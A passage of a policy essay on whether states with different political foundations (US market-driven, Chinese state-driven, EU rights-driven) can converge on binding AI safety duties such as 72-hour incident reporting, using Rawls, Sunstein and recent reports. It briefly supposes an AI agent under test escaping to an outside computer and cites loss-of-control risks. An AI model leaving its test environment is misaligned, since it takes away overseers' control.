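# Whether States with Incompatible Foundations Can Converge on Shared International AI Safety Standards

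## What it would mean for states to converge

International AI safety standards are rules that would apply in more than one country to companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Proposals differ in detail but often include the same few duties: testing models before release, reporting serious incidents to an authority, and accepting heavier obligations for the most capable models. No treaty imposes these duties worldwide. Countries make their own laws, and they disagree about individual rights, how far markets should run without the state, and what a government may demand in the name of public order.

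The United States, China and the European Union could each enact the same duty while disagreeing about why developers owe it. Suppose each passes a law requiring a company to tell a named authority within three days if it loses control of one of its models or if someone steals a copy. Members of Congress might defend the law as a matter of national security, Chinese officials as a matter of social stability, and members of the European Parliament as a way to protect people's rights, which a runaway system could violate. The operative clause would still be the same in all three jurisdictions, and a company that failed to report would be breaking the law in each.

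In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major companies to report such incidents. Without those systems, neither government could reliably notify the other, because companies could keep incidents to themselves.

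States converge in this sense when their binding domestic laws impose matching duties. They can do this without sharing a political philosophy, but a joint declaration alone is not enough.

### The models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so legislators cannot regulate it by a single intended use, as they would a pacemaker, and need another way to identify it in law.

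The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Laws that use this measure set a threshold, typically 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and impose special duties above it. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, since a better-designed model can reach the same ability with less. But developers can estimate it in advance, and it can be counted without agreement on what "dangerous" means.

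There are other ways to decide which developers and models a standard covers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has proposed covering only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 instead uses a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The choice affects convergence because any legislature can copy a FLOP count or a revenue limit, but China cannot copy into its law a test that the United States will not let it see.

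Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights". Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, creating an "open-weight" model that anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can fulfil a duty to monitor a model after release, or to switch it off, only if they still control it, and they largely lose that control when they publish the weights.

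Private corporations develop most of the advanced AI systems, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. This is largely because frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and highly paid staff, and companies can raise the money from investors and earn it back from customers more readily than most public research bodies can. An AI standard therefore requires each government to regulate private companies through its own laws and regulators, whereas a classic arms-control treaty requires each government to limit weapons it owns.

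### Three foundations, and how far to trust the labels

A state's foundation consists of the political and ethical commitments it uses to justify its laws. In the best-known typology, the legal scholar Anu Bradford distinguishes an American market-driven model, a Chinese state-driven model and a European rights-driven model. In *Digital Empires* (2024), a book extract published by ProMarket, she calls them "varieties of digital capitalism", which implies that they have some common ground.

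Bradford's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* gives a fuller account of the American, Chinese and European models. The American model, in her account, rests on faith in markets and a limited role for government, on the grounds that regulation slows innovation and threatens individual liberty, especially free speech. The Chinese government wants technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens communicate. The EU starts from fundamental rights and a fair marketplace, and regards intervention as necessary to protect both. Bradford writes that Americans worry that governments do not understand technology, while Europeans worry that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy.

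In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a review of Bradford's book and two others, Huq (2025) argues that the labels do not predict very well what governments do. He mainly criticises the American label. Military spending helped to create Silicon Valley, and federal money has supported its firms ever since. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in incentives for making semiconductors at home, and in 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or face a ban.

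Events since then have strengthened his case. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the June 2026 order a notable shift from a nearly hands-off approach, one that gives the National Security Agency and the Treasury central oversight roles. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and the order expressly may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This is a journalist's aside and carries limited weight, but if it is even roughly right, the market-driven state has been vetting models before release for security reasons.

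The Chinese label has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out commerce. Bradford herself lists economic growth among Beijing's aims. China's 2023 rules on generative AI restrict content linked to the "subversion of state power", but according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Chinese policymakers had already relaxed some rules and their enforcement by early 2024 to avoid stifling industry. An official in Beijing deciding how demanding a pre-release test should be faces some of the same pressure as one in Washington. Still, Huq keeps this label while doubting the other two. He thinks it describes means rather than ends, since almost any government wants growth and harmony but few pursue them through censorship and surveillance on China's scale.

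The treaties of 1951 and 1957 that began European integration concerned markets and did not mention individual rights. The European Court of Justice started to review Community measures against fundamental rights only in 1969. When the EU negotiated its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy worried that strict rules for the models underlying many applications would hurt innovation.

Bradford can reply that she describes central tendencies and never claimed that ideology explains every policy. Huq anticipates this reply and objects that it makes her thesis hard to test, which seems fair. But they are partly discussing different things. Bradford's typology is a decent guide to how a government will justify a law, but a poor guide to whether it will intervene at all. This is mildly encouraging for convergence on a duty, because the three powers differ less in what they do than in how they explain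 it.

A list of three approaches is also too short. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, tabulates six, adding Britain's reliance on existing sector regulators, Brazil's rights-based bill and South Africa's emphasis on sovereignty and development. India, which appears in neither list, wants a framework for the Global South that encourages domestic innovation. Such tables also date quickly because they treat a state's current policy as evidence of its foundations, and an election can replace the policy even if the foundations change slowly. Wa Nkongolo's entry for the United States, for example, rests on a 2023 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

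### What counts as a safety standard

People use the word "standard" for at least three things. A technical specification defines how to measure or build something, for example how to test whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and what score counts as a failure. A process duty requires a developer to carry out a procedure, such as writing a safety plan and following it, but leaves much of the content to the developer. A legal obligation adds an authority, a deadline and a consequence for failing to comply.

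One law can contain all of these. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts summarises it, would impose process duties on covered developers, who would have to test for serious risks and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators would have a legal obligation to report an imminent risk of a listed kind to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A technical specification would then cover how to test for such a risk.

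Process duties are the easiest to agree on, because two governments can both require a "safety plan" while expecting it to contain quite different things. Specifications leave less room for that, but they become outdated. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that technical standards for managing risk need updating as the technology advances, and that there is no global consensus on what AI safety is or how to benchmark it. Two laws that match this year can diverge by next year even if neither legislature amends them.

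### How an international rule gets into domestic law

The most formal route is a treaty that each state ratifies under its own constitution. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties, and in the EU, the Council concludes agreements, usually after the European Parliament has consented. Treaties primarily bind states, so most also need domestic legislation before a regulator can enforce them against a company. The Carnegie Endowment expected this route to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and expected non-binding declarations and norms to come first.

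An American president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate's two-thirds vote, under authority granted by Congress or the president's own powers. Such an agreement is faster to make than a treaty but easier for a successor to abandon, and by itself it seldom gives an agency new power over a private company. Some understandings are even less formal and have no written text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks contained the commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

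Parallel legislation needs no agreement, because one legislature can copy another or several can arrive at similar rules separately. Huq's example crosses the supposed gap between market-based and rights-based approaches to regulation. In 2024 Colorado enacted an AI law that, like the EU's, sorted systems by the magnitude of the risk. The lack of an agreement makes parallel legislation suitable for governments that distrust each other, but it also leaves each of them free to repeal its law.

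Finally, a statute can state a duty and refer to a technical standard for the detail. When the standards body revises the standard, what the duty requires in practice changes without a vote. If American, Chinese and European laws referred to the same standard, their duties could match closely even if the three legislatures had never negotiated. The difficulty is who writes the standard. Huq cites the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who object that the EU's AI Act relies on companies' own judgments of risk and on standard-setting organisations that industry dominates.

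### A scale for claims of convergence

Claims that states are converging on AI safety can refer to very different achievements. A scale of five steps keeps them apart.

1. Shared words: governments publish the same sentences, or nearly. In September 2026 the White House and China's State Council issued almost identical texts on their new dialogue, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, except that the American one had "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese one had "AI".
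2. Shared guidance: governments endorse the same non-binding instructions. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, though the United States rejoined the agency in 2023 without adopting it.
3. Shared statute: legislatures enact matching duties. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models that deal with safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out, though three American states are a much easier case than three world powers.
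4. Comparable enforcement: authorities apply the duties in similar ways. Huq cites the legal scholar William McGeveran's finding that American and European privacy regulators have converged in style, although their statutes differ.
5. Changed company conduct: firms do something they would not otherwise have done. A 2021 study that Huq cites found that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, cut the personal data that regulated firms captured by about a tenth, while making the people still in the data easier to track.

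Domestic adoption begins at the third step. As of early December 2026, the US federal government had not reached that step. Tam, in *United States*, contrasts voluntary federal measures with binding duties in individual US states, and none of the serious frontier AI bills in Congress had become law.

A state can reach one step toward convergence and miss the next. The whole EU shares a single text in the GDPR, yet five years after it took effect, national authorities had left some 85% of complaints undecided, according to a count by the campaign group noyb, cited by Huq. California may face a milder version of the problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written a year after the state passed its frontier AI law, treats California's choices in implementing that law as consequential well beyond the state.

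The steps also don't have to come in order. The regulators McGeveran describes became more alike without a shared statute. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord in which they made promises directly to the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These were still promises in early December, but if the companies meet those deadlines, their conduct will have changed without a new law.

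### Four views

There are four main views of how far up this scale states with incompatible foundations can move. The first, which draws on the philosopher John Rawls and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that states can share rules without sharing the reasons for them. The second is that a common danger is enough, because governments that fear the same catastrophe will take the same precautions whatever else they believe. The third is that political foundations change what "safety" means, so the same wording would impose different duties in Beijing and in Brussels. The fourth and most pessimistic is that rivalry and sovereignty rule out binding common standards. Trump came close to endorsing this view when he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported.

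## The view that states can share rules without sharing reasons

In 1947 the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told a UNESCO conference in Mexico City that people with opposed philosophies could still agree on what to do. He separated practical conclusions, such as a list of rights, from the justifications people give for them. A Christian and a rationalist who both believe in a democratic charter will defend it with incompatible arguments, and each will think the other mistaken. Maritain thought it mattered a great deal which of them was right, and he had no doubt about his own answer, but he believed they could act together without settling the question first.

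UNESCO surveyed thinkers about the basis of human rights. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the project, wrote in 1948 that the replies reflected nearly all national groups and ideological approaches. In the introduction to the published replies, Maritain described people from violently opposed camps who had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948, does not prove Maritain right. Government delegates negotiated it, rather than the intellectuals polled in the survey, and *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes Maritain's role in the drafting as marginal. The Soviet Union, five other communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained, even though the declaration was not legally binding.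 Maritain himself had attributed the common principles to the conscience of free peoples and had not claimed that every government shared them.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took up the idea in a 1990s essay on the conditions for an "unforced consensus" on human rights. He distinguished a norm of conduct from its justification and from the legal form a society uses to enforce it. He pointed to reformist Buddhists in Thailand who supported democracy and human rights out of a commitment to non-violence, without relying on Western ideas of individual dignity. In his view, agreement on norms could come first, but the parties should then try to understand each other's reasons, because mistrust would otherwise strain the agreement.

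### Consensus and truce

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, set a stricter standard. He asked how citizens of a single constitutional democracy could support the same principles of justice when they will never agree about religion or the purpose of life. In his model, one kind of citizen accepts toleration because her faith requires that belief be free, and a second derives it from the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third has no complete philosophy but thinks that the political values of a fair constitution normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. Rawls compares the principles they share to theorems that follow from different premises.

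Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, such as a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Sensible negotiators draft the treaty so that everybody knows neither side gains by breaking it. Both sides then comply, but each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. In an overlapping consensus, people accept moral principles on moral grounds and would go on supporting them even if their own group became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had no such consensus on toleration. Both held that a ruler should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough.

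For AI, the test is whether a government would keep a shared safety rule after gaining a lead that let it ignore other states. Rawls's standard example of an agreement that fails this test is one between states, which is a problem for anyone who cites him in support of AI treaties.

Rawls thought that a truce could become a consensus. Europeans first accepted toleration reluctantly, as the alternative to endless civil war. Most people hold their wider beliefs loosely enough to value an arrangement before they ask whether it fits those beliefs. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the beliefs and keep the arrangement. But Rawls was describing a change over generations, within societies whose citizens lived under the same institutions.

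### Decent peoples

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls extended his theory to relations between societies. He argued that liberal peoples should treat as equals the non-liberal peoples he called "decent". A decent people has no aggressive aims and consults its members, usually through the groups they belong to. Its legal system secures a short list of human rights, and its judges sincerely believe that the law serves a common good. Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan.

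The list covers life, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and the treatment of like cases alike. A liberal society can defend these as a subset of the rights of free and equal citizens. A decent society may regard people first as members of groups, and defend the same rights because members need them to fulfil their duties to the group. This is close to Maritain's idea, except that the parties who agree are whole societies instead of individuals.

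Even so, Herr (2022) acknowledges in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights* that Rawls never says peoples reach an overlapping consensus with one another. He says only, in the parallel passage about international society, that its unity does not require religious unity. Herr reconstructs the missing argument by treating the protection of basic rights as a module that fits into both liberal and decent peoples' doctrines, and she defends this for Islam. Her reconstruction is plausible, but people who cite Rawls for a consensus among states are relying on an extension of his theory that others had to complete.

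### Sunstein's less demanding version

In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a kind of agreement that does not require moral endorsement. His model was a court whose judges agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow rule, but disagree about the theory that would justify it. Legislators can likewise vote for the same endangered species statute when some want to protect species for nature's own sake, others want to keep ecosystems stable, and others think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

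*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that such agreements are useful when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. An AI reporting rule plausibly meets both conditions. An official may need to know within a week whether someone has stolen a model, and Washington and Beijing will not settle the legitimacy of one-party rule in that time.

A government can join one of Sunstein's agreements entirely out of self-interest. Such an agreement is therefore much easier to reach than a Rawlsian consensus, but it lacks Rawls's reason for expecting a consensus to last. Advocates of AI standards sometimes want an agreement that is as easy to join as Sunstein's and as stable as Rawls's, but neither theory offers both.

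### How the idea reached AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse, because building in a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who don't hold it. Human rights were one of his candidates. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and some because rights have tended to promote welfare. Defenders of human rights have also found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

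In the same year, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues applied the idea to cooperation between cultures, especially between East Asia and the West. They argued that countries can cooperate on AI without agreeing on every principle, and that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding contributes to mistrust and overestimate how much real conflict of values does.

Stix and Maas wanted to reconcile two groups of researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms, the other with more speculative long-term dangers. They proposed that both groups support the same policies, for example against AI-generated disinformation, each for its own reasons. This is much easier than diplomacy because the researchers shared the aim of responsible AI policy, and neither group had to fear that the other would use a joint proposal to gain a military advantage.

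Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, came closer to international law. They proposed that AI systems respect a small set of negative rights, starting with widely accepted ones such as the rights to life and property. A negative right protects its holder from interference, while a positive right entitles its holder to something, such as schooling. They focused on duties for AI systems and the organisations that build them, and set military uses aside.

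A right not to be killed gives a company a duty to report dangers to a regulator only if we add that the regulator must know about a danger to prevent deaths. A government that starts from public order can reach the same duty without mentioning rights. If three governments can agree directly on a reporting duty, they need not first agree on negative rights, so Sunstein's route to the minimal set is shorter.

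### Deriving one duty from three foundations

The duty in the earlier example, to report a stolen model or a loss of control within 72 hours, could also cover serious failures. This broader rule can be derived step by step from each of Bradford's three foundations.

A European legislator can start from the state's obligation to protect people's lives, security and privacy, including against private companies. A failing or stolen model may harm people who never used it and who cannot protect themselves because they do not know about the danger. The developer usually learns of the problem first and may prefer to keep quiet. Officials can limit the harm only if they hear in time, so the state should require developers to report promptly.

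A Chinese official can start from social stability and the state's authority to preserve it. Criminals could use a model to disrupt payments or spread panic. Local managers have an incentive to hide bad news from their superiors, and a problem may be much harder to contain by the time it becomes visible. The official can therefore conclude that a company has no right to withhold information the authorities need to keep order.

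An American legislator might start with a presumption against regulation and look for a reason to override it. One reason is that developers left to the market will disclose too little, because disclosure loses them customers while much of the harm from an incident falls on outsiders. Another is security, since a stolen frontier model could end up with a hostile government. A reporting duty addresses both problems and leaves the company free to decide what to build and sell, which is a strong point in its favour for someone who dislikes licensing.

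The three arguments differ mainly in their first step, the moral premise, which only has to establish that the harm is the government's business. After that, they rely on nearly the same factual claims: the company knows first, has reasons for silence, and holds information that loses value quickly. This suggests that states can more easily share duties to provide information than duties that prohibit a use or restrict what a model may output, because the latter depend more on values.

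Each foundation supports a reporting deadline long enough for a company to find out roughly what happened and short enough for the authorities to act, but none implies 72 hours in particular. No government gives up a principle by accepting three days instead of two, so negotiators can choose a number as they would choose a common format for a form.

However, someone who already knows the conclusion can usually derive it from almost any starting point. The same public-order premise could also support a rule that companies report only to the party leadership. These derivations therefore show that each government could endorse the duty for its own reasons, but they are not evidence that any government does.

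### Where the derivations part

The reasons still matter when legislators fill in the details. Carried through consistently, the three arguments would lead to roughly these choices.

| Question | Rights-based | Public-order | Market-and-security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is "serious"? | Death or injury, but also large-scale discrimination or loss of privacy | Physical harm, but also events that could cause unrest, including the spread of forbidden speech | Death, large financial loss, or a threat to national security |
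| Who receives the report? | A regulator independent of the police and security services | A ministry under political leadership | A security agency, or a commerce department that protects trade secrets |
| Does the public learn of it? | Usually, because people need to know in order to seek a remedy | When officials judge that disclosure will not cause alarm | In part, because customers benefit from knowing but rivals and attackers may too |

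The labels fit the three powers only loosely, so real laws do not follow these columns neatly. European security officials, for instance, also want secrecy, and Chinese regulators also protect consumers.

The disagreement over what counts as "serious" does the most damage to a shared standard. If unrest counts, a European government would be helping to legitimise a duty that companies could fulfil only by informing on their users. If discrimination counts, an American administration may see the standard as an attempt to export European social policy. The three lists still overlap on mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure and the theft of a frontier model's weights. Negotiators could write that overlap into the standard and let each state add to it at home. Companies would then have the same minimum duty everywhere, with additional duties in some states.

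States can accept different recipients for reports as long as each law names one. A multinational company may object, because it might have to describe a weakness in its model to a foreign ministry that could exploit it. Requiring developers to report only to the authority in their home country would reduce that risk, but would leave other countries dependent on that authority to warn them. Whether to publish reports is the easiest of the three questions to leave open, since authorities can act on a confidential report. But without publication, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government enforces the rule, which matters if another government has adopted the same rule on the understanding that both will enforce it.

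### Who can belong to the consensus

Rawls's theory covers only parties who are reasonable or at least decent, and he may not have counted every state whose companies build frontier models. To qualify, China would have to secure liberty of conscience and give its members a real part in political decisions, and many liberals would say that it does neither. Rawls called societies that respect most human rights but deny their members a meaningful political role "benevolent absolutisms", and he did not treat them as full members of the society of peoples. One could also ask whether any great power, including the United States, pursues its aims only through diplomacy and trade.

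He also wrote about peoples and deliberately avoided the word "states". He thought peoples could act from moral motives, such as allegiance to fair principles, and that states as traditionally conceived could not. But it is states that will negotiate AI standards.

Rawls's category of decent peoples has critics on both sides. Many liberals think he was too indulgent toward governments that may oppress their own members, and some interpret his theory as a modus vivendi designed to appease them. Herr answers that Rawls explicitly rejected the claim that stability among peoples can only be a modus vivendi, and that his aim was to describe an ideal. This settles what Rawls meant, but it doesn't help much in predicting how Beijing or Washington will behave. Tan's complaint is nearly the opposite, and a Chinese diplomat might well share it. Tan argues that Rawls's idea of toleration is centred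 on liberal peoples, puts everyone else in an inferior position and so violates the reciprocity it is supposed to provide.

A more promising reply is that a reporting duty requires much less than Rawls's theory was built to justify. Rawls asked which societies deserve recognition as equal members in good standing. A government can consider another illegitimate and still want that country's laboratories to report a theft, and adopting the same clause doesn't imply approval. This seems right, but it relies on Sunstein's kind of agreement, in which parties accept a rule without sharing the reasons for it. China can join on those terms without passing a test of decency, but the other parties lose the assurance that moral commitment was supposed to give them.

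### Whether a thin rule excludes anything

A principle that more states can accept may require less of each of them. Gabriel sees this problem in human rights, where negative rights have broad support but give no guidance in many situations, while positive rights give more guidance but have less support. He also cites a 2019 analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which Jobin and colleagues found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. They also found substantive disagreement about what the principles meant, to whom they applied, and how to implement them.

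Gabriel asks whether words such as fairness are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. Two governments can both endorse fairness even if one means that an algorithm should treat applicants without bias and the other means that society should share the gains from AI. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus may be premature. The documents were also not very global, since private industry had produced the largest share of them and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

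Stix and Maas argue that vague agreement is worse than useless, because the parties stop discussing their differences without having agreed on a policy. They contrast a promise that developers will ensure "responsible AI development," which doesn't specify what anyone must do, with a certification scheme that requires specific safety tests.

This objection is strong against declarations of principle and weaker against a duty like the 72-hour rule, which covers few events but is fairly exact about what a company must do when one occurs. Herr discusses the philosopher Joshua Cohen's distinction between minimalism in justification and minimalism in substance. Parties can keep the shared justification as small as possible without making the rule itself empty. For example, a developer that discovers a theft on Monday and has not reported it by Friday has broken the 72-hour rule, regardless of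 the legislature's philosophy.

The objection still has some force, because a reporting duty does not stop a company from building or releasing anything. Required testing before release comes closer, but then someone has to decide which results are unacceptable, and governments need to agree on more than procedure. The minimal set may be acceptable to so many governments partly because it lets them postpone that decision.

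### Interpreting and revising the rule

Suppose an AI agent under test reaches a computer outside its test environment. It does no damage, and the developer shuts it down within an hour. Authorities could disagree about whether the developer lost control. A regulator who cares mainly about people's rights may say no, because nobody was harmed. An official responsible for public order may want a report, because the next escape could be worse. A security agency might first ask who owned the other computer. Lawyers commonly interpret an unclear clause by considering its purpose, and these three authorities would be working from different purposes, so the same text could come to impose different duties over time.

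Rawls wrote that agreement on principles is "worthless" without agreement on how to reason about them and assess evidence. He suggested that citizens of a single democracy rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. AI safety has fewer such findings to draw on, and Chatham House has noted the lack of agreed benchmarks. Investigators from different countries could probably agree that someone copied a file of model weights at a certain time, but they would find it harder to agree that a model had become dangerous.

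Drafters can leave less to interpretation by writing rules about observable events, such as "the model ran on a computer that its developer had not authorised" rather than "the developer lost control". But precise definitions become outdated quickly, and a company can sometimes arrange its affairs to fall just outside them.

Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest another solution, in which an AI system's behaviour complies with human rights if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does under a convention listing the protected rights. The parties can then keep different theories of rights, because they accept one body's decisions about what the list requires. Domestic courts already work largely this way. It is much harder between great powers, because a government must accept rulings against it from judges who may not share its foundation. Without such a body, each state's officials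 and courts will interpret their own version of the rule.

Revising a shared rule may be harder still. Stix and Maas describe incompletely theorized agreements as a stopgap, and warn that parties who have not discussed their reasons may not know where the agreement will break down. For example, a rule that lists the theft of model weights as a reportable incident will be of little use for a model whose weights anyone can download. When officials meet to update the rule, they will have to say what it was for, and the disagreement they had set aside will return. They might still agree again, particularly if they have seen the same incidents in years of reports. Taylor's advice to learn the other side's reasons would help here, because officials who know why a partner adopted the rule can better predict which amendments it will refuse.

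### Whether the agreement would survive a shift in power

Rawls's test gives different results for different parts of the arrangement. A domestic reporting duty could survive a large shift in power. An American or Chinese government with an unassailable lead in AI would still want to know if one of its companies had lost control of a model, and it would benefit from its own rule whether or not the other state complied. The reason might be self-interest, in which case Rawls would not call this an overlapping consensus, but that self-interest depends very little on the balance of power.

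This is not true of a promise to pass the reports on. A government that warns its rival about a stolen model may reveal a weakness in its own security, and it gives the warning mainly because it expects one in return. If it pulls far ahead, it may decide that it has more to lose by sharing than by staying silent. Cross-border notification is therefore much closer to the treaty in Rawls's example, even if both states have agreed to the same text.

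A duty that delays the release of a model falls between the two. Each government has its own reasons to want dangerous models tested, but it may also fear that its companies will fall behind foreign competitors that test less. Even if it sincerely endorses testing, its willingness to keep the duty then depends partly on what other governments do. Rawls hoped that habits of cooperation would gradually turn a truce into a firmer agreement. That hope applies here too, but he was thinking of a process that took generations, and the models these rules cover change within months.

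## The view that a common danger is enough

States may not need to share moral principles, or agree to set them aside, if each wants to avoid the same few disasters. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten China as much as Europe or America, and a government can want to stop him whether it answers to voters or to a party. Thomas Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which trains diplomats and officers. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate.

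On this view, governments would all have the same selfish reason to agree, self-preservation, whereas Sunstein's judges agree on a result for different reasons. The claim is therefore mostly about incentives, and one can examine it by asking what each government gains and loses from a rule.

The Cold War provides a good precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. American officials did not have to think better of communism to do this. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

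Greminger's own precedents include the ozone layer, infectious disease, nuclear proliferation and climate change. Climate change fits his case badly because it shows that a common danger can lead states to negotiate without making any of them pay for the remedy. Nearly every government says it fears a hotter climate, yet fossil fuels still dominate, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

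### *The Essential Convergence*

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) is the fullest attempt to show that this is already happening with AI. The Mumbai think tank's 90-page report proposes a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks". Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, was the principal author and launched the report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China*, a press note from ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, the report compares Brazil, China, the EU, India, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, South Korea and the United States.

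Waslekar and his team find four extreme risks in the policies of these eight jurisdictions, under various names:

- cyberattacks that AI systems largely carry out themselves, and AI in nuclear command systems, where it could leave leaders less time to decide;
- help for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons;
- manipulation of public opinion on a very large scale;
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

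They want states to agree on definitions of the extreme risks, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together, but otherwise to keep their own laws. ICT4Peace reported that at the launch Waslekar suggested a compute threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, common standards for testing before deployment, and a register of dangerous incidents.

The compact itself would be more ambitious. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), a review of the report, describes the compact's five pillars. States would sign an accord on unacceptable uses, adopt a common protocol for managing frontier risks, and exchange reports of incidents and near misses. A multilateral insurance facility would cover only developers that met safety standards. A "two-key" system would require both the developer and an independent body to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

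The report also proposes "demand-side governance", in which countries that import AI set safety conditions for any system sold in their markets. This would let a country without a frontier developer influence companies that want to sell there.

Manipulation fits less well than the other items on the list. The Chinese government would not use the report's terms and call it a threat to democratic processes, though it could share the worry about social trust. According to the press note, the compact's minimum safeguards would address two "ultimate dangers": irreversible loss of control and AI that enables weapons of mass destruction. Any kind of government can fear both, so this narrower list is a better basis for the argument.

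### How much of the evidence is law

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), first published in Forbes, reviews the evidence for each safeguard. GCSP also hosted the launch, so its account is sympathetic. The table sorts its examples by legal status.

| Safeguard | Binding law | Draft bill or voluntary scheme | Guidance or technical standard | Laboratory or company framework |
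|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra scrutiny above a compute threshold | South Korea's AI Framework Act and its decree | The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House | A framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | None cited |
| Testing before release | The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models | The US executive order of June 2026 | TC260 standards | Shanghai AI Lab with Concordia AI; G42 in the Emirates |
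| Incident reporting | State laws in California and New York | None cited | Chinese "frameworks", not named | G42 |

The evidence for the American federal government is a draft and a voluntary scheme, and for China it is mostly technical standards and one laboratory's framework. The legal evidence is weakest for the two states whose agreement would be most surprising and would matter most. The article also says that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, but Strategic Foresight Group's own summary describes both as still "developing legislative approaches".

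The report's sponsors were more careful in places than the article's title. According to the press note, emerging laws and policies "can create" convergence, which is a claim about the future. Founding Fuel describes the report as concluding that AI safety governance is becoming more multipolar, with no single regulatory model expected.

It also states, awkwardly for its own thesis, that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks because the perception of risk varies with a country's level of AI development and commercial use. For a government that mostly imports AI, fraud and deepfakes may be more pressing than a model that escapes its developer. States can therefore face a common danger without all of them recognizing it as one, and only the dangers they recognize will influence their laws.

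### A minimal set from scientists

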